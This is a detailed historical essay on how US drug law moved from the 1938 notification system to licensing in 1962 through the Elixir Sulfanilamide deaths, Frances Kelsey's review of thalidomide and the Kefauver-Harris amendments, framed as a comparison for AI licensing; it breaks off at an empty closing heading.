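# Thalidomide, the 1962 Kefauver-Harris drug amendments, and whether AI licensing waits for a disaster

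## How a drug reached the American market before 1962

The Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments, a United States law passed in 1962, require a company to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that reviews new medicines, that a drug is effective as well as safe before selling it. Congress passed the amendments within months of learning how narrowly the country had avoided approving thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad. One of the strictest licensing systems for any product thus came just after a near miss, and some people expect advanced AI to follow the same path. They claim that legislatures adopt strong licensing only after a visible disaster or near miss, a pattern that can be called crisis-driven licensing. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI policy, similarly describes the FDA's history as a series of scandals that Congress answered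 with laws.

From 1938 to 1962, American drug law was a notification system. Under such a system, a company tells a public authority what it plans to sell, waits for a fixed period, and may then go ahead unless the authority objects. Before 1938, companies did not have to notify anyone. Under licensing, or premarket approval, a company may not sell a product until the authority approves it. Both systems can require the same paperwork, but if the authority does nothing, the product goes on sale under notification and stays off the market under licensing.

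### The 1906 Act and the Elixir

In 1906, Congress passed the Food and Drugs Act, the first comprehensive federal consumer protection law. The FDA summary *How did the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act come about?* explains that the act banned adulterated and misbranded food and drugs from interstate commerce. The economist Marc Law defines adulteration as the cheapening of a product with impure or inferior ingredients. Misbranding is false labeling. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (Junod, 2018) reports that Harvey Wiley, the government chemist behind the act, expected fairly gentle enforcement, in which his chemists would find bad products by testing them and explain the violations to the makers, who would then reform.

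The act did little to restrict claims about what a medicine could do. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on misbranding did not cover therapeutic claims. A year later Congress amended the act to ban "false and fraudulent" claims, which required prosecutors to prove fraud as well as falsehood. The producer of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed for diabetics, stood trial under the amendment and won. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, observed that a diabetic who took the harmless weed in place of insulin would die just as surely as if it were poison. In the 1930s FDA officials put Banbar in an exhibition of products they could not remove from sale, alongside a radium tonic that killed its users slowly and an eyelash dye that blinded at least one woman.

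In 1937, companies did not have to test a drug for safety before selling it, and the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, sold one without doing so. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) gives the fullest account. Sulfanilamide, an early drug against streptococcal infections, was already in safe use as a tablet and a powder. In June, a Massengill salesman reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. Its laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, and the company sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" from early September. Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys. Several medical journals had already reported that it was toxic, and a few simple animal tests would have shown this.

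On October 11 doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported a number of deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the solvent as the poison. A New York physician told the FDA three days later, and the agency assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to recovering the drug. They read thousands of sales slips and tracked down Massengill's 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after Texas authorities had jailed him. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons the firm had made and distributed, and those six killed more than 100 people. Cavers, writing the following year, put the toll at 73 or more and perhaps over 90; Wax (1995), in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, counted 105. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* divides that same total into 71 adults and 34 children.

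The legal basis for all this was the word "elixir" on the label. An elixir is by definition an alcoholic solution, and the product contained no alcohol, so the FDA could seize it as misbranded. As Ballentine points out, the agency would have had no power to recover the product if Massengill had called it a "solution". Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, complained in public that he had to proceed on a "technical and trivial charge". The agency also asked a pharmacology laboratory at the University of Chicago to identify the toxic ingredient. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch*, Frances Kelsey, who received the thalidomide file 23 years later, was one of the students who worked on the problem.

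### Whether the poisoning produced the 1938 Act

President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938, eight months after the deaths. *Part II*, the chapter on 1938 in FDA's official history, credits public outcry with both the new drug provisions and the bill's passage. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, use the 1938 Act to examine this kind of story. They note that scholars of regulation now routinely trace new statutes to crises, tragedies or scandals. In the mechanism they take from Lawrence Rothenberg, a dramatic event shows what an unobstructed market can do and stirs up the public, whose outcry pushes elected officials to regulate. Rothenberg treats this "tragedy narrative" as an alternative to capture theory, which holds that regulation tends to serve the regulated industry.

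Cavers helped draft the original bill in 1933 and wrote its history five months after it became law, so he is a good source for checking whether a tragedy produced the law, though he admitted he was biased. His chronology suggests that it did not. Rexford Tugwell, then an assistant secretary of agriculture, started the revision in the spring of 1933, and Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced the bill that June. Cavers wrote that over the next five years there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. The industries aimed to make it narrow. The Senate passed a version on March 9, 1937, six months before Massengill shipped its first bottle.

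The deaths did not bring quick passage either. In mid-November both houses asked the Secretary of Agriculture for a full account, which he gave in *Elixir Sulfanilamide—Massengill* (1938), but the House did not act on the main bill before that autumn's special session ended. Much of the fighting in 1938 was over issues other than poisonous drugs. Congress first had to decide whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission would police drug advertising, and in March the Commission won. Then apple growers, who feared strict limits on insecticide residues, insisted on a broad right to challenge the new law's regulations in court. Ballentine's judgment that the Elixir hastened enactment may well be right, but a food and drug law of some kind was probably coming anyway.

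Public anger is the hardest part of the mechanism to find in Cavers's account. He wrote that the public at large knew little or nothing of what was happening in Congress. By his count, the New York Times put the bill on its front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after Roosevelt signed the bill, consumer organizations were still writing to the FDA to ask about its progress. Cavers blamed publishers who feared for their advertising revenue, and that grievance may have biased his account. Newspapers and radio stations did carry urgent warnings about the Elixir itself, and people can be frightened of a medicine without following a bill. Still, the steady pressure he describes came from national women's organizations and a small group of legislators and officials who had been at work for years.

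The poisoning had a much clearer effect on the law's contents. None of the earlier bills would have stopped Massengill from selling an untested drug, and Cavers thought the disaster could easily have happened even if one of them had passed. After the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill on new drugs. It barred the sale of any drug not generally recognized as safe unless the seller held an official finding that the drug was "not unsafe". This would have created a licensing system, and the Senate passed the bill without debate on May 5, 1938. But the text that became law came from a parallel House bill by Virgil Chapman of Kentucky, and it allowed companies to sell without any official finding. More than 100 deaths therefore led Congress to require a premarket check, but not a license. Cavers believed Congress would never have accepted a broad licensing system, and he doubted that the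 science of the day could have supported one.

### The sixty-day clock

Section 505 of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) set out the procedure for any "new drug", which meant roughly a drug that qualified experts did not yet generally recognize as safe for the use on its label. Drugs already on the market under the 1906 law were exempt as long as their labels made the same claims about use. The Act gave the powers to the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then housed the FDA. A new drug went through the following steps.

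1. The company filed a new drug application, the file that a company submits to the FDA to be allowed to sell a drug. It contained full reports of the safety investigations, the drug's ingredients and composition, a description of how the company made and packed it, any samples the agency wanted, and the proposed labeling.
2. Filing started a clock. On the sixtieth day the application became "effective", and the company could ship the drug across state lines.
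3. Before the sixtieth day the FDA could postpone the effective date by written notice, to no later than 180 days after filing.
4. Before the effective date the FDA could also refuse the application, after giving the company notice and the chance of a hearing. It had to find that the safety tests were inadequate, that the results showed the drug to be unsafe or failed to show it to be safe, that the manufacturing controls were poor, or that it had too little information to decide. The company then had 60 days to appeal to a federal court.
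5. Once the drug was on sale, the FDA could suspend the application if later experience or new tests showed danger, or if the company had made an untrue statement of a material fact. This too required notice and the chance of a hearing.

At the fourth step, a company had to show that its drug was safe, and the government could refuse an application because the data were thin. But the government had to act to keep the drug off the market. If a reviewer was overworked, missed the problem, or let the deadline pass, the drug became legal to sell. The workload made this a practical concern. Companies submitted more than 13,000 applications between 1938 and 1962, or over 500 a year, according to *A Therapeutic Disaster Results in Better Regulation*, published by the trade site Oncozine. Reviewers could also hold a drug back by returning its application as incomplete before the sixtieth day, as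 Kelsey did with thalidomide.

Under the 1938 law, a drug application became "effective", and it could do so without anyone at the FDA approving it. The FDA's official history and many later writers call this system "pre-market approval", which is a loose description. When Congress moved to true licensing in 1962, it needed a transitional clause to deem every "effective" application "approved".

### What the 1938 Act left out

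Every ground for refusal in section 505 concerned safety or the quality of manufacture, not efficacy, which is whether a drug does what its maker claims. A company with a harmless but useless drug could therefore file a sound application. In FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the agency's historian John Swann notes that in selected cases FDA staff decided that a drug could not be safe unless it was also effective. That reasoning made sense for a disease like diabetes, as Banbar shows. But officials made this judgment case by case, and companies had no general duty to prove that their products worked. Congress created that duty in 1962 by inserting the word "effectiveness" beside "safety" in the 1938 text.

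Before 1962, the FDA could still act against false claims. The 1938 Act treated a drug as misbranded if its labeling was "false or misleading in any particular", and prosecutors no longer had to prove fraud. As before, though, officials had to find the false claim after the drug was on sale and prove their case in court, one product at a time. They also had no authority over most drug advertising, because the Federal Trade Commission had won jurisdiction over it.

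The other gap concerned drugs not yet on sale. A company cannot gather evidence about a drug without sending it to doctors, so section 505(i) required the Secretary to write regulations exempting drugs "intended solely for investigational use" by experts qualified to investigate safety. The section, a single sentence, set no limit on how many doctors could receive an unapproved drug or how many patients they could give it to. It did not require the company to show the FDA a plan or any animal results before sending out the drug, or require doctors to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

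The sixty-day clock did not limit distribution under this exemption. A company could supply a drug to as many doctors as it chose to call investigators, whether or not it had an application pending. According to Swann, FDA officials pictured a typical drug investigation as the work of a few dozen clinicians. In thalidomide's case, more than 1,000 doctors gave the drug to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients.

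## Thalidomide and the American application that was never approved, 1957–1962

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide in November 1957 under the name Contergan, and West Germans could buy it without a prescription. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015), companies sold it in 46 countries, and it became one of the best-selling drugs in the world. It was also a teratogen, a substance that causes malformations in a developing embryo or fetus. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* puts the number of children affected at about 5,000 in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, with many more deaths before birth. Other estimates of the worldwide total are as high as 20,000. About 40 percent of the affected babies died at birth or soon after.

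The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. The FDA never let the application take effect. The agency later counted 17 American births affected by the drug.

### A sedative sold as harmless

The claim that thalidomide was unusually safe was based on tests in mice. In 1956 three Grünenthal researchers reported that oral doses above 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight did not kill the animals, while 300 milligrams of phenobarbitone, a standard sedative, killed half of them. Existing sleeping pills carried a risk of suicide, so a pill on which nobody could overdose was appealing. But *The History of Thalidomide* points out that the researchers never measured how much of the drug reached the blood. Thalidomide barely dissolves in water, and the mice survived largely because they absorbed so little of it. George Somers,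 chief pharmacologist at the Distillers Company, which sold the drug in Britain and the Commonwealth, raised the possibility of poor absorption when he repeated the tests. He later found that a finely ground suspension in sugar solution was highly toxic to mice. Grünenthal had just begun to sell a similar preparation as a sedative for children.

The first published study in people was no better. It described 300 patients but had no placebo group and did not state how long they took the drug. Widukind Lenz, the Hamburg pediatrician who later traced the malformations to thalidomide, wrote that neither paper should have been accepted for print. The low standards of the 1950s only partly explain these flaws. The researcher who introduced meprobamate, another sedative, in 1954 had fed it to rats for more than a year, bred them and examined the offspring. Nobody gave thalidomide to a pregnant animal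 before people were taking it. *The History of Thalidomide* defends animal experiments, so it may be biased toward blaming careless testers rather than the tests, but the gaps it lists are plain from the papers themselves.

The advertising went well beyond this evidence. Companies gave doctors samples to pass on to patients with morning sickness, because the drug also relieved nausea. *Life situation of women impaired by Thalidomide embryopathy in North Rhine-Westphalia* reports that advertisements outside Germany called it "free from untoward side effects", and that marketers deliberately gave the impression that it was safe for pregnant women.

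Grünenthal had early warnings of a different harm, nerve damage. From April 1959 pharmacists and doctors told its representatives about patients with cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness. That October a neurologist named Voss asked the company whether the drug could damage nerves, because he had seen three patients with nerve inflammation after a year of taking it. Grünenthal replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice". When another neurologist, Frenkel, wrote up 20 cases, company representatives tried to persuade him to withdraw or delay the paper. He refused, but the paper did not appear until May 1961. By the end of that month doctors had linked at least 1,300 cases of nerve damage to long-term use, and Grünenthal had to move the drug to prescription-only sale.

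### Merrell's application and the sixty-day letters

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the FDA on August 1, 1960. In the autobiographical reflections that the FDA published, she recalled that thalidomide was about her second application. Her supervisors gave it to her because she was new and they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill. The file ran to four volumes, each about the size of a big-city phone book. The agency then had 12 or 13 medical officers reviewing new drugs, several of them half-time.

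Merrell wanted to sell the drug as Kevadon. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, the company recommended it for a long list of problems that included alcoholism, asthma, cancer and poor schoolwork. Three people reviewed the file, and each found something wrong:

- Lee Geismar, the chemist, had trained in Germany and could read the original German reports. She found mistakes in Merrell's translations, and some questions about the drug's chemistry were still open in January 1961.
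- Jiro Oyama, the pharmacologist, thought the animal results looked good but asked whether the animals had absorbed the drug. Somers had raised the same doubt in Britain.
- Kelsey, who reviewed the human studies, found the claims "too glowing" for the evidence. The file held reports from about thirty doctors, and many of them were closer to testimonials than to studies.

Kelsey had some practice in judging such reports. At the Journal of the American Medical Association in the early 1950s, she and her fellow reviewers kept an informal list of doctors who repeatedly sent in poor papers. Eight years later, she saw many of the same names in drug applications to the FDA.

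Under the 1938 law, Merrell could start selling on the sixtieth day unless the FDA acted. A formal refusal required notice and the chance of a hearing, but reviewers could more simply write to the company before the deadline, saying that its application was incomplete and listing what was missing. The old deadline then no longer applied, and a new sixty-day period began when the company resubmitted the application with more material. An objection from any one of the three reviewers was enough, but the letter had to be specific, and reviewers thought it unfair to put a file aside and object at the last moment. On the fifty-ninth day, someone checked that a letter had gone out if there was cause for concern. Kelsey had heard that the FDA had once missed a deadline and a drug had become legal by default.

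She and her colleagues sent Merrell such letters for more than a year. Each time Merrell supplied more data, the reviewers found further gaps. FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* describes her as refusing to approve the application. In practice she did, but the agency never took the legal step of refusing it. The company could resubmit as often as it liked, and a complete file or a single missed deadline would have let Merrell sell the drug.

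Merrell had filed its application in September, hoping to sell Kevadon by the end of the year, because Christmas was the best season for sedatives. Joseph Murray, a bacteriologist who handled the application for the company, grew frustrated and telephoned often. In her FDA reflections, Kelsey was fairly forgiving about this, since companies naturally wanted their drugs approved. She suspected that Merrell had filed such a poor application because the drug was already selling well in Europe and approval looked certain.

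### From nerve damage to pregnancy

In late January or early February 1961, Kelsey came across a letter in the British Medical Journal from Leslie Florence, a doctor in Scotland. Florence described four patients who had taken thalidomide for eighteen months to two years and developed numbness and tingling in their feet, then their hands. Their symptoms eased when they stopped taking the drug but did not go away. The issue was dated December 31, but Kelsey remembered that a mail strike had delayed the agency's copy. She did not think a simple sleeping pill should damage nerves, and she wrote to Merrell for more information and better proof of safety.

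Murray had seen the letter too, but over several telephone calls he did not mention it until Kelsey asked. He then went to Europe and reported on his return that the nerve damage was not very serious and might come from a poor diet. Kelsey asked for supporting documents and asked Merrell to question its American investigators, who found several cases of nerve damage. In April the company argued instead that thalidomide was safer than barbiturates because people could not use it to kill themselves. Kelsey thought there was some truth in this, but not enough to outweigh what was still unknown about the drug.

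On May 25 Kelsey wrote to Murray that Merrell had apparently known about the nerve damage without disclosing it forthrightly. He considered the letter slightly libelous. The FDA later investigated whether Merrell had been negligent in this, but as far as she could recall, the investigation established nothing. European labels already warned of nerve damage, so if Merrell really learned of the problem from a journal, it knew very little about a drug it was trying to sell.

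The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy, since a fetus might be exposed for up to nine months to a drug that could injure an adult in three or four. Doctors had also learned recently that fetuses and newborns could react to drugs very differently from adults. The antibiotic chloramphenicol had proved especially toxic to very small babies, whose livers could not break it down. Some women who took hormones to prevent a miscarriage had given birth to girls with partly male features. Several pediatricians at the FDA were already working on guidelines for drugs in infants.

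Merrell knew of no problem in pregnancy, but its only study covered women late in pregnancy. It was unwilling to do another, though it agreed to a prominent label warning against taking the drug during pregnancy. In September 1961 the company brought its investigators to a conference, where some of them regarded the FDA as obstructive. By Kelsey's account, the criticism stopped when someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, because everyone could see that there were no data.

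By that autumn the two sides were discussing what the label should say. Merrell was willing to warn about both nerve damage and pregnancy, but Kelsey said the company "never quite satisfied our demands". They were still discussing the label when the news arrived from Germany. If it had come some months later, Kevadon might well have been on sale with a warning. A label would have protected some women, but the drug did its damage between about the fifth and seventh weeks of pregnancy, when many women do not yet know they are pregnant.

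### How Lenz and McBride found the link

In 1959 a Munich gynecologist, Weidenbach, described a child with phocomelia, a malformation in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing. He found no similar case in the German literature or in the records of a Bavarian institution that went back to 1913. In September 1960 two doctors showed a pediatric meeting two severely malformed children born on consecutive days in the same small town. A clinic in Krefeld saw four cases of limb deformity from 1950 to 1959, then 13 in ten months. By August 1961 Lenz estimated that severe defects of the long bones had become ten times as common in Hamburg, and perhaps a hundred times as common in some towns farther west.

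Lenz was certain that all these cases had a single cause, but the drug was hard to identify. When he asked one family what the mother had taken, they gave him a list of ten drugs that did not include Contergan. Thalidomide was also an unnamed ingredient in some mixtures, so a woman could take it without knowing. Another pediatrician, Weicker, came close to identifying it that August. He had data on 20 cases, and five of the mothers had mentioned Contergan. He stopped suspecting the drug because he had heard that Americans used it widely, and the United States seemed to have no epidemic.

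Kelsey described this mistake further in her FDA reflections. Weicker had written to American medical centers to ask about similar deformities, and only one, in Merrell's home city of Cincinnati, reported any. FDA records show that one of the company's investigators, there or elsewhere, had delivered deformed babies. A letter from the German firm had implied that the drug was on sale in the United States, so Weicker expected far more American cases than he found and discounted the few he had.

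In November Lenz visited two more families and learned that both mothers had taken Contergan. He told Weicker, who went back through his larger collection and found 34 mothers who had used the drug. Lenz telephoned Grünenthal, which promised to send representatives within a few days, but he thought the matter too urgent to wait and sent a registered letter on November 16. Two days later he presented his findings at a conference in Düsseldorf. According to an account from Sydney University Press, his figures showed that 41 of 46 mothers of children with phocomelia had used the drug. Time's *Sleeping Pill Nightmare* adds that many of the mothers had taken it late in the second month of pregnancy, when the limbs are forming.

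William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, had suspected the same thing five months earlier, with much less evidence. On May 4, 1961, he delivered a baby with a blocked bowel and malformed arms. It was the first case of phocomelia he had seen at his hospital, which delivered 4,000 babies a year. A second baby with similar limbs was born twenty days later, and a third on June 8. He read the three mothers' notes and found that each had taken only one drug, Distaval, the Australian name for thalidomide. Later accounts credit a midwife, Pat Sparrow, with suspecting the drug first. The hospital stopped using it on June 13. McBride twice asked a professor of pharmacology to test it in animals, but the professor did not think the evidence justified the expense. McBride also told Distillers' Australian representatives, and the London office received his report on November 21.

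McBride's letter to The Lancet, *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities* (McBride, 1961), appeared on December 16 and was the first published report linking thalidomide to birth defects. He wrote that about 1.5 percent of babies have some congenital abnormality, but that almost 20 percent of women who had taken thalidomide in pregnancy had babies with multiple severe abnormalities. Lenz (1962) replied under the same title that he had seen 52 malformed infants whose mothers had taken thalidomide in early pregnancy.

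Lenz started with malformed children and asked what their mothers had taken, which showed that the drug could account for most of the epidemic. McBride's letter estimated the risk by reporting what share of the women who took the drug had malformed babies. His figure of 20 percent is rough, since it came from one doctor's observations over a few months, but it is so far above the usual rate that it is hard to explain by chance.

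Grünenthal and Distillers withdrew the drug from Germany and Britain by the end of November. As late as April 1962, Josef Warkany, perhaps the leading authority on teratogens, doubted that thalidomide was responsible, because some women who took it had normal children and some mothers of affected children denied taking it. Most of the women with normal children had taken it outside the stage of pregnancy when it causes harm, and many of the mothers who denied taking it had unknowingly taken mixtures that weren't labeled as containing it. Warkany later wrote that the real proof came when the epidemic disappeared after the withdrawal.

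### What Kelsey suspected

Murray called the FDA on November 30, 1961, to say that the German firm was withdrawing thalidomide over a possible link to birth defects. Some writers believe Kelsey had already suspected that the drug could harm a fetus, while others treat her simply as a reviewer who would not accept poor data.

There is evidence that she was worried about the fetus. She asked about pregnancy months before anyone had published a link to birth defects. She had more reason than most reviewers to think of it, because she had studied the antimalarial drug quinine in embryos during the war. University of Chicago Magazine notes that her research on how pregnant animals and their embryos process drugs later helped her judge the danger of thalidomide.

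Kelsey's own account is more modest. In her FDA reflections, she said she and her colleagues "were not thinking in terms of absent arms or legs necessarily". They reasoned that a drug that harmed an adult might also harm a child. She described their objections as theoretical, based largely on the lack of any evidence that the drug was safe, and said nerve damage had concerned the reviewers more than pregnancy. She was very surprised when Murray called with the news. Citing a paper Kelsey published in 1988, Kim and Scialli likewise write in *Thalidomide* that she held up approval because of nerve damage and the possible effects of treating pregnant women, since nobody had yet attributed birth defects to the drug.

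Kelsey raised pregnancy only after she had read Florence's letter in early 1961, and by then the reviewers had held the application back over weak clinical reports and unfinished chemistry. If Merrell had filed a competent application in September 1960, Kevadon could have gone on sale in November, before the letter appeared in print. Poor data therefore kept the drug off the market for the first five months, and concern about the fetus was an additional reason after that. Kelsey was speaking decades later, and memory is unreliable, but people who misremember an episode that made them famous usually exaggerate their foresight. She seems to have suspected some harm in pregnancy but not to have foreseen malformed limbs.

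Drug company executives later spread a story that she had delayed the application out of laziness. This makes little sense, because under the sixty-day rule thalidomide would have gone on sale if she had done nothing.

### The American patients

UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* quotes Swann, the FDA's historian, calling the case the agency's "most impactful near-miss". President Kennedy was more careful in the summer of 1962, after the press had made Kelsey a heroine. Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* quotes him saying that "the drug was given to many patients on an investigational basis".

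Merrell had sent about 2.5 million tablets to a thousand or so American doctors, and several hundred of the patients who took the drug were pregnant. Kelsey learned from Merrell's instructions to its salesmen that they were to tell doctors the drug was about to be approved. The purpose was to make doctors familiar with the drug, and the company told many of them that they need not bother much with records. A guest on The Diane Rehm Show's *Thalidomide and FDA* (2010) described doctors who handed out the pills and asked patients to report back on how they felt, with no controls. Many patients did not know that the drug was experimental. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* refers to the "so-called clinical trials", which the exemption for investigational drugs allowed Merrell to run this way.

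The FDA did not know how far the drug had spread. When Kelsey asked for a list of investigators in 1961, she was looking for nerve damage, and her letter covered only doctors who had used the drug for about four months or longer. Merrell gave her thirty or forty names. The agency took this to be everyone, and the mistake slowed the recall:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 30, 1961 | Merrell tells the FDA about the German withdrawal and stops its trials |
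| December 5, 1961 | Merrell sends a warning letter to a limited number of investigators |
| March 8, 1962 | Merrell withdraws its application |
| March 20, 1962 | Merrell writes to all the doctors who had received the drug |
| April 6, 1962 | Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins just back from Germany, shows Kelsey photographs and case histories |
| April 11, 1962 | The FDA asks Merrell for a complete list of doctors |
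| April 25, 1962 | Merrell supplies more than 1,000 names |
| July 20, 1962 | The FDA learns that Merrell has completed its recall |

Most of the doctors heard nothing from Merrell for almost four months after the Germans stopped selling the drug, and the recall took nearly eight months. When Taussig called the FDA, she did not know that Americans had been taking thalidomide. The agency then sent inspectors to the doctors to collect leftover tablets and ask about pregnant patients.

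From these visits and from birth statistics, the FDA linked ten cases of phocomelia to tablets that Merrell had distributed and at least seven to drugs that the mothers had obtained abroad. Together these make up the usual figure of 17. Licensing could not have prevented the cases linked to drugs obtained abroad, and the 1938 law as it stood did not prevent the other ten.

Kelsey did not claim that the count was complete. Doctors had given out the pills casually, some parents did not want publicity, and nobody counted miscarriages or stillbirths. The government was also looking for cases that would support a prosecution rather than for every affected child. In *Wonder Drug* (2023), Jennifer Vanderbes argues that Merrell distributed thalidomide much more widely than most accounts describe and that the drug harmed many more American babies. About 50 Americans who believe they are victims sued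 in 2011, but the courts held that they had waited too long.

A higher number is plausible. If 200 of the pregnant patients took the drug in the dangerous weeks, then at McBride's rate of 20 percent, about 40 births would have been affected. Nobody knows how many did, and some of Merrell's patients took it only in late pregnancy, when it no longer deformed limbs. Individual claims are also hard to check after sixty years, since similar deformities existed long before thalidomide and can have other causes. Kelsey thought there were probably not many more cases.

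A comparison with Canada, where pharmacies sold the drug until 1962, suggests how much harm the United States avoided. Canada had more than 150 cases, according to Sydney University Press. The United States had about ten times as many people, so the same rate would have meant more than 1,500 cases. Even if the true American number were five times the official count of 17, it would be 85.

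## How a stalled drug bill became law, 1959–1962

A bill to tighten drug law had been in the Senate for fifteen months by July 1962, when Merrell finished recalling thalidomide from American doctors. Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, had introduced it for reasons unrelated to thalidomide, mainly because he thought medicines cost too much.

### Hearings about prices

In December 1959, Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry as chairman of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee. He had made his name investigating organized crime and had run for vice president with Adlai Stevenson in 1956. The public was already worried about drug prices. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) reports that spending on medicines rose as doctors adopted new antibiotics, corticosteroids and diabetes pills. In 1958 the Federal Trade Commission had published a study of how companies made and priced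 antibiotics.

Kefauver's staff compared what drugs cost to make with what druggists and patients paid. He later took the figures to the Senate floor, and the Congressional Record (1962), the official transcript of debates in Congress, includes many of them:

- The Swiss company CIBA offered reserpine, a tranquilizer, to the American military for 52 cents per thousand tablets. It charged American druggists $39.50.
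- Patients paid nearly 30 cents a tablet for Schering's brand of prednisone, an arthritis drug. McKesson & Robbins sold the same compound for about 3 cents.
- Fifty tablets of the tranquilizer Thorazine cost 51 cents in France, where a French company had discovered it. They cost $3.03 in the United States, where the seller, Smith Kline & French, had done none of the research.

In 1959, 15 large drug companies had sales of between 2.4 and 4.6 times the cost of their goods. Among 50 large manufacturers in other industries, Coca-Cola had the highest ratio, at 2.3, and General Motors had a ratio of 1.2. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the drug companies because they had to pay for research and marketing out of the difference, but their profits were high even after research costs. Kefauver said that Smith Kline & French earned about 38 percent on its investment that year, after taxes.

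The question of whether drugs worked came up along the way. Swann, the FDA's historian, said in an FDA interview that a former company executive complained to the subcommittee about misleading advertisements, then surprised people by adding that some of the products didn't work. In another case, a company advertised its nitroglycerin by citing a favorable article in the Journal of the American Medical Association, but the article was about a different form of the drug. A tablet that patients swallow is quite different from one that dissolves under the tongue, so the article was no evidence that the company's product worked.

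### What the committees removed from S. 1552

Kefauver introduced his bill, S. 1552, on April 12, 1961. Its official title described it as a bill to amend the antitrust laws. The versions that he and his subcommittee put forward included three patent provisions meant to bring prices down:

- Three years after receiving a drug patent, a company would have had to license it to competitors, for a royalty with a fixed maximum.
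- Slightly altered versions of existing drugs would have had to pass a new test before they could receive a patent.
- Companies would have had to file their agreements about drug patents with the Patent Office.

Other provisions would have required companies to show that new drugs were effective, hold a government license for each drug at each plant, give doctors better information about side effects, and display a drug's generic name. Kefauver expected the generic-name rule to help with prices too, because a patient with a prescription for "prednisone" could shop around instead of having to pay Schering's price for its brand, "Meticorten."

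The drug industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers fought the bill hard. According to Swann, some of Kefauver's fellow Democrats also opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first.

The subcommittee held more hearings from July 1961 to February 1962 and approved a revised bill on March 8. The full Judiciary Committee, under James Eastland of Mississippi, then sent it to a separate subcommittee on patents, which held back two of the three patent provisions and proposed changes to the third.

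President Kennedy did endorse one important part of the bill that month. In a message to Congress on consumer protection, he recommended that companies show new drugs to be effective as well as safe. The efficacy rule therefore had his support four months before thalidomide became front-page news. He did not ask for compulsory patent licensing.

The bill suffered another setback in June. Richard Harris's *The Real Voice* (1964), a history of Kefauver's campaign, describes a private meeting on June 8 at which Senate aides worked out a milder text with administration officials and lawyers for the drug companies. Nobody invited Kefauver, who found out three days later and denounced the meeting on the Senate floor.

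The committee's bill replaced all three patent provisions with a clause that let the Patent Office ask the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the FDA's parent department, for information about drugs. Companies would have to register their plants but would not need a license for them. Eastland said the bill granted all but one of the requests Kennedy had made in an April letter. Kefauver thought his original bill was stronger in most respects. Both could be right, since Kennedy had asked for less than Kefauver had.

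### Eighty-seven days

Americans could already have read about thalidomide that spring. Helen Taussig described the malformations to the FDA in April and then to Congress. The New York Times and the Associated Press ran a couple of reports, but Swann says press interest basically ended there.

Kefauver's staff then leaked the story to the Washington Post. They knew that Kelsey, a government doctor, had held out against a drug company, which gave the paper an American subject. Morton Mintz's article ran on the front page on July 15 under the headline "Heroine of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market", according to the news site Capital & Main. Newspapers across the country and abroad picked up the story, and Congress finished the bill within three months.

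| Date in 1962 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 15 | The Washington Post publishes Mintz's story |
| July 19 | The Judiciary Committee sends its weakened bill to the Senate |
| August 1 | Kennedy warns at a press conference that Americans may still have thalidomide in their medicine cabinets |
| August 3 | Kennedy writes to Eastland proposing seven amendments |
| August 6 | The committee begins a series of meetings on the amendments |
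| August 7 | Kennedy presents Kelsey with the highest federal award for civil servants |
| August 20 | The committee unanimously approves a stronger bill |
| August 23 | The Senate passes it, 78–0 |
| September 27 | The House passes its own version |
| October 3 | The Senate accepts a compromise between the two versions |
| October 4 | The House accepts the compromise, 347–0 |
| October 10 | Kennedy signs the law |

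The committee sent its weaker bill to the Senate four days after Mintz's story, but Eastland said the committee reconsidered the text in light of thalidomide only after sending it.

Published summaries disagree about some of these dates and votes. Kefauver introduced S. 1552 more than a year before the Judiciary Committee reported it on July 19, 1962, but some summaries give that later date as its introduction, which would make the bill look like a response to the story. Nobody voted no in either roll call, but some summaries list the votes as 78–22 in the Senate and 347–88 in the House because they count members who did not vote as opponents. The Congressional Record shows that 22 senators were absent on August 23, and party leaders announced that all of them would have voted yes. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) dates passage by both houses to October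 2, while Voteview's *87th Congress > House > Vote 226* dates the House roll call to October 4.

At the signing, Kennedy handed Kefauver the pen while Kelsey stood nearby. The law is also named for Oren Harris of Arkansas, its House sponsor.

### What the crisis rescued, added and left out

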